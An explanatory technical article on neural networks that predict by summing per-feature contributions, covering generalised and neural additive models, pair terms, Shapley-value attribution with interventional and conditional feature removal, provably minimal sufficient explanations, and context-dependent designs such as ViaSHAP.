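# Neural networks that predict by adding up feature contributions

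## What it means for a prediction to be a sum of feature contributions

Many prediction models work on tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. The model turns a row into a prediction, such as a price or the probability of a default. An ordinary neural network mixes the features from its first layer onward, so its output alone doesn't show how much income affected an applicant's result. Some networks instead end by computing one number per feature, adding these numbers to a constant, and deriving the prediction from the total. Income's contribution to an applicant's total is then a number that anyone can look up.

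In symbols, such a model has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \cdots + \phi_K .$$

On the left, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected value of the outcome $y$ for the case at hand, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. On the right, the constant $\beta$ is the baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, meaning the amount it adds for this case. The sum of the baseline and all the contributions is the model's score. A model that chooses among several classes has one score per class, and each contribution is then a vector with one entry per class.

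The link function $g$ converts a prediction into a score. For a house price, $g$ can be the identity, so the score is the predicted price. For a probability $p$, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and its inverse turns a score back into a probability. Machine-learning papers often call this inverse the "link function".

A feature's contribution is meaningful only relative to the baseline term. Adding 5 to everyone's contribution from age and subtracting 5 from everyone's contribution from income would change no prediction. To remove this ambiguity, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, subtract each feature's average contribution over the training data and add these averages to a single constant, the baseline. A positive contribution then raises the score relative to the baseline, and a negative one lowers it.

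### Generalised additive models

The form comes from statistics. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) credits the plain additive model to Friedman and Stuetzle, who suggested it in 1981. Hastie and Tibshirani combined it with link functions and named the result in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986). They started from linear regression, in which each feature contributes a coefficient times its value, and replaced every straight line with a smooth curve whose shape the data determine. On the Stanford heart transplant data, for example, their curve for age showed risk staying about level until 45 and then climbing steeply. A quadratic fit to the same patients showed risk falling and then rising, but the initial fall may be an artefact of forcing a parabola onto the data.

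Additive models fit one curve per feature because a smooth surface over all the features at once is hard to estimate. A smoother estimates the outcome at a point by averaging over nearby cases, and with many features few, if any, cases are nearby. If the data are spread evenly, a window covering a tenth of one feature's range holds a tenth of the cases, while a window covering a tenth of the range of each of five features holds one case in 100,000. Widening the window brings in cases that are no longer similar. Hastie and Tibshirani called this problem, the curse of dimensionality, the "chief motivation" for the additive form, since each curve requires neighbours along only one feature. Their second reason was that the form makes each feature's contribution easier to interpret. They conceded that the additive model may itself be a biased estimate of the true surface, but hoped that this bias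 would be much smaller than that of a smoother in many dimensions.

Their main example concerns 306 patients who had breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital. They modelled the log-odds of surviving five years as a sum of three curves, for age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. Straight lines explained 7 percent of the deviance (the counterpart, for probabilities, of variance in ordinary regression). Curves explained 13 percent but used roughly nine effective parameters instead of four. They gave two reasons for adding on the log-odds scale. First, a sum of curves can take any value, so a model that adds up probabilities directly can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Second, a difference in overall risk between two populations changes only the constant, which suits medical problems where the general risk is known and researchers want to learn what modifies it.

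### A worked example in log-odds

Suppose a model of loan default has a baseline term of −2.0. For one applicant, it adds +1.2 for a short credit history, −0.4 for a steady job and +0.7 for existing debts. The terms sum to a score of −0.5, so the probability of default is $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.38. The baseline alone would give a probability of 0.12.

On the scale of the score the +1.2 is simply +1.2. It multiplies the odds of default by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ whatever else is true of the applicant. In probability it has no fixed size. Added first, it takes the score from −2.0 to −0.8 and the probability from 12 to 31 percent, a rise of 19 points. Added last, it takes the score from −1.7 to −0.5 and the probability from 15 to 38 percent, a rise of 22 points. The same happens to the other two features:

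| Contribution to the score | Points of probability if added first | Points of probability if added last |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 (credit history) | +19.1 | +22.3 |
| −0.4 (job) | −3.6 | −9.7 |
| +0.7 (debts) | +9.5 | +14.6 |
| Total: +1.5 | +25.0 | +27.2 |

The probability rises by 25.8 points, and neither column adds up to that. The curve that turns log-odds into probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so how much a contribution changes the probability depends on the starting log-odds. The contributions add up exactly to the score but not to the probability, so listing them in percentage points requires choosing an order in which to add them or averaging over orders.

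### Strictly additive models and context-dependent contributions

Whether a contribution such as "+1.2 for a short credit history" applies to short credit histories in general or only to one applicant depends on how the network computed it.

In a generalised additive model, each contribution depends only on its own feature, $\phi_i = f_i(x_i)$. The curve $f_i$ is the feature's shape function, and a model built this way is strictly additive. Every applicant with the same credit history receives the same contribution of +1.2 from that feature. Neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each feature, are also strictly additive. Plots of all the shape functions show the entire model, so a reader can see how a different credit history would change the score by reading another point off one curve.

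Other networks compute each contribution from the whole row, $\phi_i = \phi_i(x_1, \dots, x_K)$, so the contributions are context-dependent. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) proposed ViaSHAP, in which one network takes in all the features, outputs one number per feature and class, and sums them. ShapPFN, from *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026), does the same inside a network pretrained on many synthetic tables. In such networks, a short credit history might add 1.2 for one applicant and subtract 0.3 for another who earns more. Plotting a feature's contribution against its value therefore gives a scatter of points rather than a single curve. If an applicant's credit history changes, the contributions of job and debts may change too.

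The two formulas look similar and produce the same kind of bar chart for a single case, but they differ in which functions they can represent. A strictly additive model cannot represent an interaction, which is an effect of two or more features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Context-dependent contributions can add up to any function $F$ of the whole row. For example, setting $\phi_1(x) = F(x) - \beta$ and all the other contributions to zero makes the sum exact, but it is worthless as an explanation. Such contributions are therefore informative only if something further constrains how the network divides the total. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes an intermediate design with several candidate outputs per feature and a context-dependent gate that weights them, so that each feature's contribution can vary with context but only between an upper and a lower bound.

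### Contributions computed afterwards

For an ordinary network, contributions have to be computed after training by a separate procedure, called a post-hoc explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the SHAP method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that six existing procedures all fit the same kind of second model to the original model, one whose output is a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. Their KernelSHAP method runs the trained network on many copies of a row with different features masked, then fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

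A second model built to explain the first can be wrong about it, and different explanation methods give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This makes additive networks appealing. Agarwal and colleagues write that their plotted curves are "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, which is correct for a strictly additive model. For a context-dependent model it is correct in a weaker sense, because the contributions are the numbers the network added up, but it could have added up quite different numbers and made the same prediction.

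### Completeness, Shapley values and the removal of features

Completeness is the property that the baseline and the contributions sum exactly to the model's score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a sanity check. That seems about right, because different sets of contributions can add up to the same score.

The best-known rule for the split comes from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ features in the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

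$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ when all features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average effect over all orders of arrival. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule for dividing a game's total among its players that always distributes the full total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the total, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

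If an unknown feature contributes zero to the score, the rule gives contributions of +20.6, −6.8 and +12.0 percentage points to the probability in the loan example. These sum to 25.8, but the 20.6 depends on the applicant's job and debts, whereas the +1.2 contribution to the score did not.

With two features the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

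Sarpong and Commey apply it to a pure interaction, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1), with zero standing in for an unknown value. The output is 0 when only one feature is known and 1 when both are, and each feature's contribution is ½. If the stand-in values are (1, 0) instead, $x_2$ contributes 1 and $x_1$ contributes 0, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

Most models need a value for every feature, so researchers have to replace the value of a hidden one. They can use a fixed value, but they mostly average over plausible values. Interventional removal draws these values from the data at large, ignoring the known features, while conditional removal draws them from cases that match the known features. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

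*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows with an example how much they can differ. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it never uses $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the point (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is a difference of ½ to divide between the two features.

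Under interventional removal, learning $x_2$ gives no information about the value of $x_1$ that the model will receive. The expected output stays at ½, so $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets ½. Under conditional removal, learning that $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises to 1. Now $x_2$ contributes ½ when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, which averages to ¼, and $x_1$ also gets ¼. Half the total is therefore assigned to $x_2$, even though the model doesn't use it. Both splits satisfy completeness because their contributions sum to ½.

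Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional removal is the right notion, but in their own example it evaluates the model at $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$, a combination that never occurs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both kinds of removal have serious problems, since conditional removal avoids such inputs but requires a further model of how the features depend on one another. The choice also matters well beyond Shapley values, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 explanation methods that simulate the absence of features.

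In a strictly additive model under interventional removal, revealing feature $i$ changes the expected score by $f_i(x_i)$ minus its average, whichever other features are already known, so the Shapley value equals the centred shape function. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, for features with any dependence among them. They also ran KernelSHAP on a trained additive model, and the estimates for the feature they plotted fell almost exactly on its curve. Under conditional removal, the Shapley value and the centred shape function can differ. The model $f = x_1$ is strictly additive and its shape function for $x_2$ is zero, but $x_2$ still got a Shapley value of ¼. When a model contains interactions, the Shapley value splits each one evenly among the features involved, so a feature's Shapley value varies with the other features.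 A network that outputs Shapley values for such a model therefore needs contributions that can depend on other features.

### Three questions about a contribution

When a network computes its score by adding feature contributions, they always sum to the score, but this guarantees little about the individual contributions. Sena and Azevedo trained ShapPFN with and without a loss term that pushes the contributions towards interventional Shapley values. The sum is exact in both versions, but agreement with KernelSHAP, measured by $R^2$, was 0.96 with the term and 0.18 without it.

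One can test whether the contributions describe how the model behaves by changing its inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) did this for rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the score falls when that feature is set to its average. It still shows what "true to the model" means, because conditional values can give some credit to features the model doesn't use, and changing those features doesn't help the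 applicant.

Whether the contributions also describe the world is a separate question. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the value entered into a program from the property of the person that it records. We can compute how entering a higher income changes the score, but actually earning more also changes other things about the person, and the model may not represent any of those changes correctly.

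Here the preference between the two kinds of removal can reverse. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that keeps only a few features. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did, because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and conditional removal gives some of its credit to the others. When the researchers instead fitted an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, interventional values spread the credit too. How well contributions reflect the world therefore depends partly on which of several similarly accurate models one has trained.

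## Networks with a separate subnetwork for each feature

The neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues replaces each shape function with a small neural network. Each subnetwork receives a single feature, so its output can be drawn as a curve, and the model adds the outputs together. Most later designs keep this structure and change one part of it, such as how the model computes the curves or which pairs of features get their own term.

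### Building and training the model

In the standard version, each subnetwork takes in one number, passes it through three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and outputs one number. The units are ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. A table with 20 features needs 20 subnetworks, each for a different feature. The model's score is the sum of their outputs and a bias.

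All the subnetworks train together. For each batch of rows, backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error in the model's predictions, and the weights in every subnetwork are then adjusted to reduce that error. Because the error is measured only on the summed prediction, the model adjusts the curve for credit history to improve that sum, given what the other curves currently contribute.

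Agarwal and colleagues centre each curve at zero and let the bias term set the average score, so a user can delete a curve from the trained model without changing that average. They suggest doing this with race in a model that predicts reoffending, where the race curve gave Black defendants a higher risk. If race were left out before training, correlated features could take over its effect, so they would train with race and set its curve to zero afterwards. This removes only the part of the effect that the race curve captured.

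Training runs differ in their random starting weights and in the rows of data they use, so they produce different curves. Agarwal and colleagues average the predictions of 20 models and plot the curves of up to 100 models on the same graph. The shape is uncertain where the curves spread apart, often because there are few cases there.

### Fitting sharp jumps

Some real effects are abrupt, and ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth them out. Agarwal and colleagues showed this smoothing with an artificial dataset of 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. They gave each point its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels for that point. Fitting these data requires a curve that jumps from point to point. After 10,000 passes through the data, a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units and another with three hidden layers had both still learned fairly smooth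 curves.

The slope of a ReLU unit is its weight, so a steep jump needs a very large weight. A steep unit also keeps rising to the right of the jump, so other units have to cancel the rise there. A network of these units can represent the jagged curve, but training in small batches doesn't fit it. Training did fit the curve when each step used the whole dataset.

Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU,

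$$h(x) = f\bigl(e^{w}(x-b)\bigr),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $f$ is an activation function. The slope is now $e^w$. At $w = 4$ it is about 55, and at $w = 5$ about 148, so a small change in the parameter makes a large change in steepness. For $f$ they use a ReLU capped at a maximum, usually 1. With $w = 4$ the output climbs from 0 to 1 within 0.018 of $b$ and then stays flat, so each unit is almost a step, and adjusting its steepness changes the curve only nearby. Initialisation matters as well: the units fit jagged curves only when $w$ started out around 3 to 4, which makes the untrained curve jagged already.

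A sum of a thousand steps can also follow noise, so these networks need strong regularisation. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, and the resulting curve is an average over many thinned networks, smoother than any one of them. The training objective adds two penalties to the prediction error $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell(x,y) + \lambda_1 \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k(x_k)^2\Bigr] + \lambda_2\,\gamma .$$

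An output penalty keeps each contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one. The weight decay term, $\gamma$, keeps the weights small. Feature dropout switches off whole subnetworks at random. When two features are correlated, this spreads the effect over both instead of assigning it all to one.

The output penalty and feature dropout therefore affect how the model divides credit among features, as well as how smooth the curves are. Agarwal and colleagues tuned both for accuracy and ended up with feature dropout at zero on four of their five real datasets.

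It's less clear how often exp-centred units are necessary for real data. The tuned models used them on two of the five datasets. On card fraud, they raised the area under the precision-recall curve from about 0.974 to 0.980. On intensive-care deaths, exp-centred units and ordinary ReLUs both reached about 0.829, but the exp-centred units gave jumpier curves, so accuracy alone wasn't enough to decide which curves to trust. One of those jumps came from filling in missing blood-oxygen readings with the average. The house-price model used ordinary ReLUs, and its curve for longitude still jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles.

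### Splines, Potts's networks and boosted trees

Statisticians originally fitted additive models by backfitting. To update one feature's curve, this procedure holds the other curves fixed, computes what they leave unexplained, and smooths that remainder against the feature. It repeats this for each feature in turn until the curves barely change. The curves were usually splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and these tend to smooth out real jumps in the data.

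William Potts proposed generalised additive neural networks in 1999. As Agarwal and colleagues describe them, each feature started with a single hidden unit. A person then looked at plots of the partial residuals, which show what is left for one feature to explain, and added or removed hidden units before retraining the network. This took so much work that the subnetworks stayed at one to five units, and the method never produced accurate models at scale.

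Explainable boosting machines, which grew out of work by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues from 2012 on, build each feature's curve from decision trees. The algorithm fits a shallow tree to the current errors using one feature, adds it to that feature's curve, and moves to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) points out that boosting gradually extends the existing curves, whereas backfitting learns each one afresh in every cycle. A sum of trees is a step function, so it fits jumps easily, but an accurate model can need millions of trees.

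Neural additive models were about as accurate as explainable boosting machines in the original comparison. Their advantage is that gradients can pass through them, so they can be parts of larger networks. Agarwal and colleagues used one on data from over 3,000 Covid-19 patients. For each patient, it output the parameters of a second model that predicts the risk of death under different treatments. They trained both models together, which tree-based curves don't allow.

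Related outcomes can also share subnetworks. In the multitask version, each feature has several subnetworks, and each outcome combines their outputs with its own weights, giving one curve per feature and outcome. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial tasks that had the same effects for two features and differed in the third. The mean squared error was 0.712, compared with 1.083 for separately trained models. If the 5/6 they give for the added noise is its standard deviation, noise alone contributes 0.69 to the mean squared error, so the multitask model had little room to improve.

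### Pair terms

To represent interactions, which strictly additive models cannot, the common extension known as GA²M adds functions of two features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A heat map can show a pair term, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) acknowledges that using pair terms gives up some interpretability for accuracy, because heat maps are harder to read than curves.

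Suppose a loan model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default if an applicant has both a short credit history and high debts, and nothing otherwise. Changing either feature removes the whole 0.8, so it could equally be credited to either one, but crediting it to both would count it twice. Two separate curves cannot replace the term either. In any sum $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, a short history has the same effect at high and low debts, but here it adds 0.8 at high debts and 0 at low debts. The model therefore lists the 0.8 under the pair. A chart with one bar per feature needs a rule for dividing it, such as the equal split that Shapley values make. There is also a separate ambiguity, because parts of the pair term can be moved into the single-feature curves, or the reverse, without changing any prediction.

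*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of interaction that covers larger groups of features. A term on a group of features is an interaction if it can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the group.

### Choosing the pairs

Twenty features form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Nobody can inspect a heat map for every pair, so the model has to keep only a few of them.

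Lou and colleagues introduced FAST, the standard method for choosing feature pairs, in their original 2013 work on GA²M. It fits the single-feature curves first, then measures how well each pair explains the remaining errors and keeps the best pairs, typically ten or fewer. GAMI-Net, a neural version from 2021, also works in stages and considers a pair only if at least one of its features already has an effect of its own.

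Other models select features during training. NODE-GAM, which builds its curves from decision trees, starts each tree with a weighted mixture of all features. As training goes on, a "temperature" parameter falls and pushes the weights towards a single feature. The same optimisation therefore selects the features and fits the curves.

TabDistill, a method by Jia and colleagues, uses a more powerful model to find groups of features that act together. That model is TabPFN, a tabular foundation model: a network pretrained on many synthetic tables that predicts on a new table from labelled examples given as input. For each row, a procedure called SPEX runs TabPFN with different sets of features hidden and fits a formula with few terms to the outputs. An index computed from this formula measures how strongly groups of two or three features act together. TabDistill counts how often each group appears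 across the rows and adds the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine as extra terms.

In a comparison of nine methods for selecting interactions on 79 small datasets, with one to eight interactions allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 by absolute error on the regression tasks, ahead of FAST at 4.64 and a method that takes its rules from a random forest at 5.16. Its lead was clearest when the model could have only a few interactions. Ranks don't show how large the gains were, and part of the lead may come from TabDistill's ability to choose groups of three features, since FAST was limited to pairs.

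The selections were also unstable. When SPEX was limited to 100 instead of 500 runs of TabPFN with features hidden, only 60 percent of TabDistill's eight interactions stayed the same. When FAST was cut from 500 samples to 100, 58 percent stayed the same. An interaction that appears in the finished model has some support in the data, but a missing one may have ranked only slightly below one that was selected.

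### What the variants change

A neural additive model grows quickly with the number of features. A subnetwork of the standard size has 6,401 parameters, so a thousand features require 6.4 million. Neural basis models share most of this. One network turns any single feature value into a set of basis functions $B_1, \dots, B_M$, and each feature has only its own weights for mixing them:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_{im} B_m(x_i).$$

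With 100 basis functions, each new feature adds 100 weights. The model is still strictly additive, and a reader sees the same kind of curve.

Several classes can share curves in a similar way. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) uses one shape function per feature and multiplies it by a separate coefficient for each class. This saves parameters, but a feature's curves for different classes can differ only in scale and sign, so an effect that rises steadily for one class cannot be U-shaped for another.

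Bayesian versions compute the uncertainty of each curve from a probability distribution over the model's weights, whereas Agarwal and colleagues trained many models and looked at how much the curves varied. Additive Gaussian processes, which David Duvenaud and colleagues proposed in 2011, put the distribution directly on the functions. One later version requires effects of different orders to be orthogonal, so that a pair term cannot also contain single-feature effects. Another, GP-NAM, approximates a Gaussian process with one layer of random, fixed wave functions and trains only the weights on them. This makes the training problem convex, so it has no poor local optima.

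All these variants leave the curves free to take any shape. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that such curves and heat maps are often too irregular to check against what experts know. He builds the model only from pair terms, and each of them must be a single hill or valley:

$$f_k(z) = a_k \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12 \bigl\| D_k R_k (z - b_k) \bigr\|^2\Bigr).$$

Here $z$ holds the values of the two features, $a_k$ is the height (negative for a valley), $b_k$ is the centre and $R_k$ is a rotation. The scaling $D_k$ can differ on the two sides of each axis, so the hill can be steep on one side and gentle on the other. Each term has eight numbers, so a model with 15 terms has 120 plus a bias.

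Koike selects the pairs during training, much as NODE-GAM selects features. Each input to a term begins as a weighted average of all features, and lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on one. He then fixes the choice and trains the remaining parameters further. If both inputs end up as the same feature, the term becomes a single-feature curve. The outcome depends heavily on the starting values, so he trains ten times and keeps the model with the lowest training error.

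For one Titanic passenger, a model with three terms adds 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a bias of −0.010. The score is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 percent chance of survival. Nearly all of the score comes from the second term. The bias here means something different from the bias in a neural additive model. Each term fades to zero away from its centre, so the bias is the score of a case far from all the centres, which may not be close to the average score.

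GAMformer (2024), by Mueller and colleagues, takes a labelled table as input and estimates the shape functions in a single forward pass, without training on that table. TabPFN takes the same kind of input but returns only predictions. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes GAMformer as the first foundation model for generalised additive models.

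### Finding the features that settle a prediction

A list of contributions doesn't show which features a prediction depends on. A feature that contributes a lot may lie on a flat stretch of its curve, where small changes make no difference, while one that contributes little may lie right next to a sharp rise or drop. One way to find out is to look for a sufficient set, which is a set of features that, when held at their actual values, guarantee the same decision however the others vary within a given range. The smallest sufficient set is the most informative.

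This is practically impossible to compute for ordinary networks. With 23 features, there are over eight million sets to consider. Testing each set is NP-hard and requires a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a range or finds a counterexample. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that strict additivity removes most of this computation.

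Suppose the model approves an applicant because the score $F(x)$ is positive, and each feature may move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The most that feature $i$ can take away from the score is

$$d_i = f_i(x_i) - \min_{|z-x_i|\le\epsilon} f_i(z).$$

The curves don't affect one another, so in the worst case these losses add up. A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when the losses of the features outside it sum to no more than $F(x)$. Releasing the features with the smallest losses first therefore keeps $S$ as small as possible.

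Suppose the score is 1.5 and five features have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The three smallest losses sum to 1.0, and adding the fourth would give 1.9, which exceeds the score. Three features can therefore be freed, and the other two are enough to guarantee the decision. The usual greedy method goes through the features in some order and frees each one if the decision remains safe. If it starts with the feature whose loss is 1.4, only 0.1 is left, so it can't free any others and returns four features. None of the four can be dropped, but the set is twice as large as necessary.

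The difficulty is that nobody knows the exact minimum of a neural curve, so the algorithm works with bounds.

1. For each feature, the verifier supplies a lower and an upper bound on the minimum of the curve. The algorithm asks whether the curve stays above the midpoint everywhere in the range. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound, and otherwise the new upper bound. Each question halves the interval, and all features can be processed in parallel.
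2. The halving stops once the intervals for the losses no longer overlap. The order of the losses is then certain even though their exact values are not.
3. The algorithm looks for the smallest $m$ such that fixing the $m$ features with the largest losses is sufficient. Fixing more features can never undo sufficiency, so there is one point where the answer changes from no to yes, and a binary search finds it.

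If the top $m$ features are not sufficient, no other set of $m$ features is, because replacing a feature in a sufficient set with one that has a larger loss keeps the set sufficient. For 23 features, the last step takes at most five queries to the whole model. Bassan and colleagues advertise this logarithmic number, but it doesn't count the queries used for sorting. Sorting requires separate queries for every feature, though each query involves only one small subnetwork, and in practice three per feature were often enough. Separating two nearly equal losses takes more queries, but the total is at most proportional to the size of the model's description.

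They compared the method with greedy search in two orders, by position in the table and by how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. The figures are averages over 50 cases per dataset:

| Data | New algorithm | Greedy, table order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit, 20 features | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
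| Home-equity credit, 23 features | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The sets are necessarily smaller, but the algorithm was slower than both alternatives on the home-equity data. The breast-cancer comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. The greedy searches averaged more than the 600-second time limit, so many must have stopped with features still left to release.

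Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with evaluations of each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points. This took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31 percent of the resulting sets on the credit data and 25 percent on the home-equity data. A plotted curve is also a sample of the function, so it can miss a narrow dip. I expect the smallest sets to be especially vulnerable to missed dips, since they leave hardly any margin in the score. The guarantee is also conservative, because it covers every combination of values within the range, including ones that never occur together in real data.

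*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of explaining a prediction depends on how the model represents its curves. With cubic splines, the smallest set of features sufficient to determine the prediction can be found in polynomial time. With neural subnetworks and continuous features, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases. This is because a deep network with a single input can extract that number's binary digits, which lets one feature encode a large search problem. If each feature takes only a few known values, one can evaluate its curve at each of them, and this difference between splines and subnetworks disappears. If the features are also independent, Shapley values are easy to compute for the model's score but remain hard to compute for its yes-or-no decision.

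### How pair terms make the search harder

The shortcut requires each feature's loss to be independent of the other features, but with interactions, the loss depends on which other features are free. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set then becomes as hard, in the worst case, as for general networks, even if each term is limited to some fixed number of features. The theorem doesn't establish that this limit can be as low as two, so the difficulty when terms involve at most pairs of features remains an open question.

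They offer two ways around the problem. One is to use a stricter test of sufficiency, which lets a free feature take different values in different terms. Suppose a feature that can be 0 or 1 appears in two terms. The first term is −2 at 0 and 3 at 1, and the second is 3 at 0 and −2 at 1. Their sum is always 1, so the feature can safely be left free. But the stricter test adds the worst case of each term, which gives −4, and rejects the set. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. In models that include all pairs of features, this method found smaller sets on average than both greedy searches on only four of nine datasets, though it was faster on eight.

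The other way is to restrict the model. Joining features that share a term into groups makes the model additive across groups, so the original argument works with groups in place of features. This is practical only if the groups stay small, which means the model can have only a few overlapping pairs. Refaeli and colleagues trained such models on the same nine datasets, and their accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of the models with all pairs. The smallest sufficient sets were smaller than the greedy ones on every dataset. On German credit data, they averaged 31 percent of the features, compared with 55 and 66 percent for the two greedy searches.

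## Networks whose contributions depend on the whole input

Suppose a network's score is the product of two features, $x_1x_2$. If each contribution may depend on both features, the network can output $(x_1x_2,\ 0)$, half of the product for each feature, or $(x_1x_2+h,\ -h)$ for any function $h$ of the two features. At (2, 3), where the score is 6, these splits could be (6, 0), (3, 3) or (106, −100). They all satisfy completeness and give the same prediction for every row, so a loss that measures only prediction error is the same for all of them. The split that training produces then depends on the network's layout and its random starting weights.

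Strictly additive models have much less of this freedom, because $h$ would have to be a function of $x_1$ alone and also of $x_2$ alone. If the two features vary independently, only a constant $h$ meets both conditions. A network with context-dependent contributions needs some other constraint, and the designs differ mainly in which constraint they use.

Self-explaining neural networks, which David Alvarez Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2018, were an early example. In the simplest version, the network computes a coefficient for each feature from the whole row, and the score is $F(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,x_i$. A penalty keeps the coefficients close to the gradient of the score, so that $\theta_i(x)$ is roughly the rate at which the score changes with feature $i$ near this row. For the product $x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. With these coefficients each feature contributes $x_1x_2$,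 so the contributions add up to twice the score. The penalty can be zero everywhere only if $F=\sum_i x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and among functions that are smooth around zero, only linear ones satisfy this. The penalty that makes the coefficients meaningful therefore also pulls the model towards a simpler function. ViaSHAP has a similar problem.

### ViaSHAP and its masked rows

For tabular data with $n$ features and $d$ classes, the ViaSHAP network of Alkhatib and colleagues outputs an $n \times d$ matrix of contributions, in which each column sums to one class's score. Their most accurate version is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which every connection applies a learned curve instead of multiplying by a single weight. ViaSHAP also works with ordinary networks, including image networks, as long as backpropagation can train them.

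The constraint comes from rows with hidden features. During training, the network processes each row as it is and also processes copies in which some features have their average value, which is zero after standardisation. Write $x^S$ for the copy that keeps only the features in the set $S$, and $\mathbf{0}$ for the row with everything hidden. For each class, the Shapley loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shapley}}=\sum_x \mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(F(x^S)-F(\mathbf{0})-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

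The network computes the contributions $\phi_i(x)$ from the complete row. For any set of features, the contributions of those features should add up to the change in score when the network receives only that set. The sets are drawn from KernelSHAP's distribution, which favours very small and very large sets.

Suppose a network gives an applicant contributions of +1.2 for credit history, −0.4 for job and +0.7 for debts. With job hidden, the other two contributions add up to 1.9. If the network scores this masked copy only 1.5 above a row with every feature hidden, the squared error is (1.9 − 1.5)² = 0.16. Training can reduce this error by changing the contributions or the masked copy's score, because the same network produces both.

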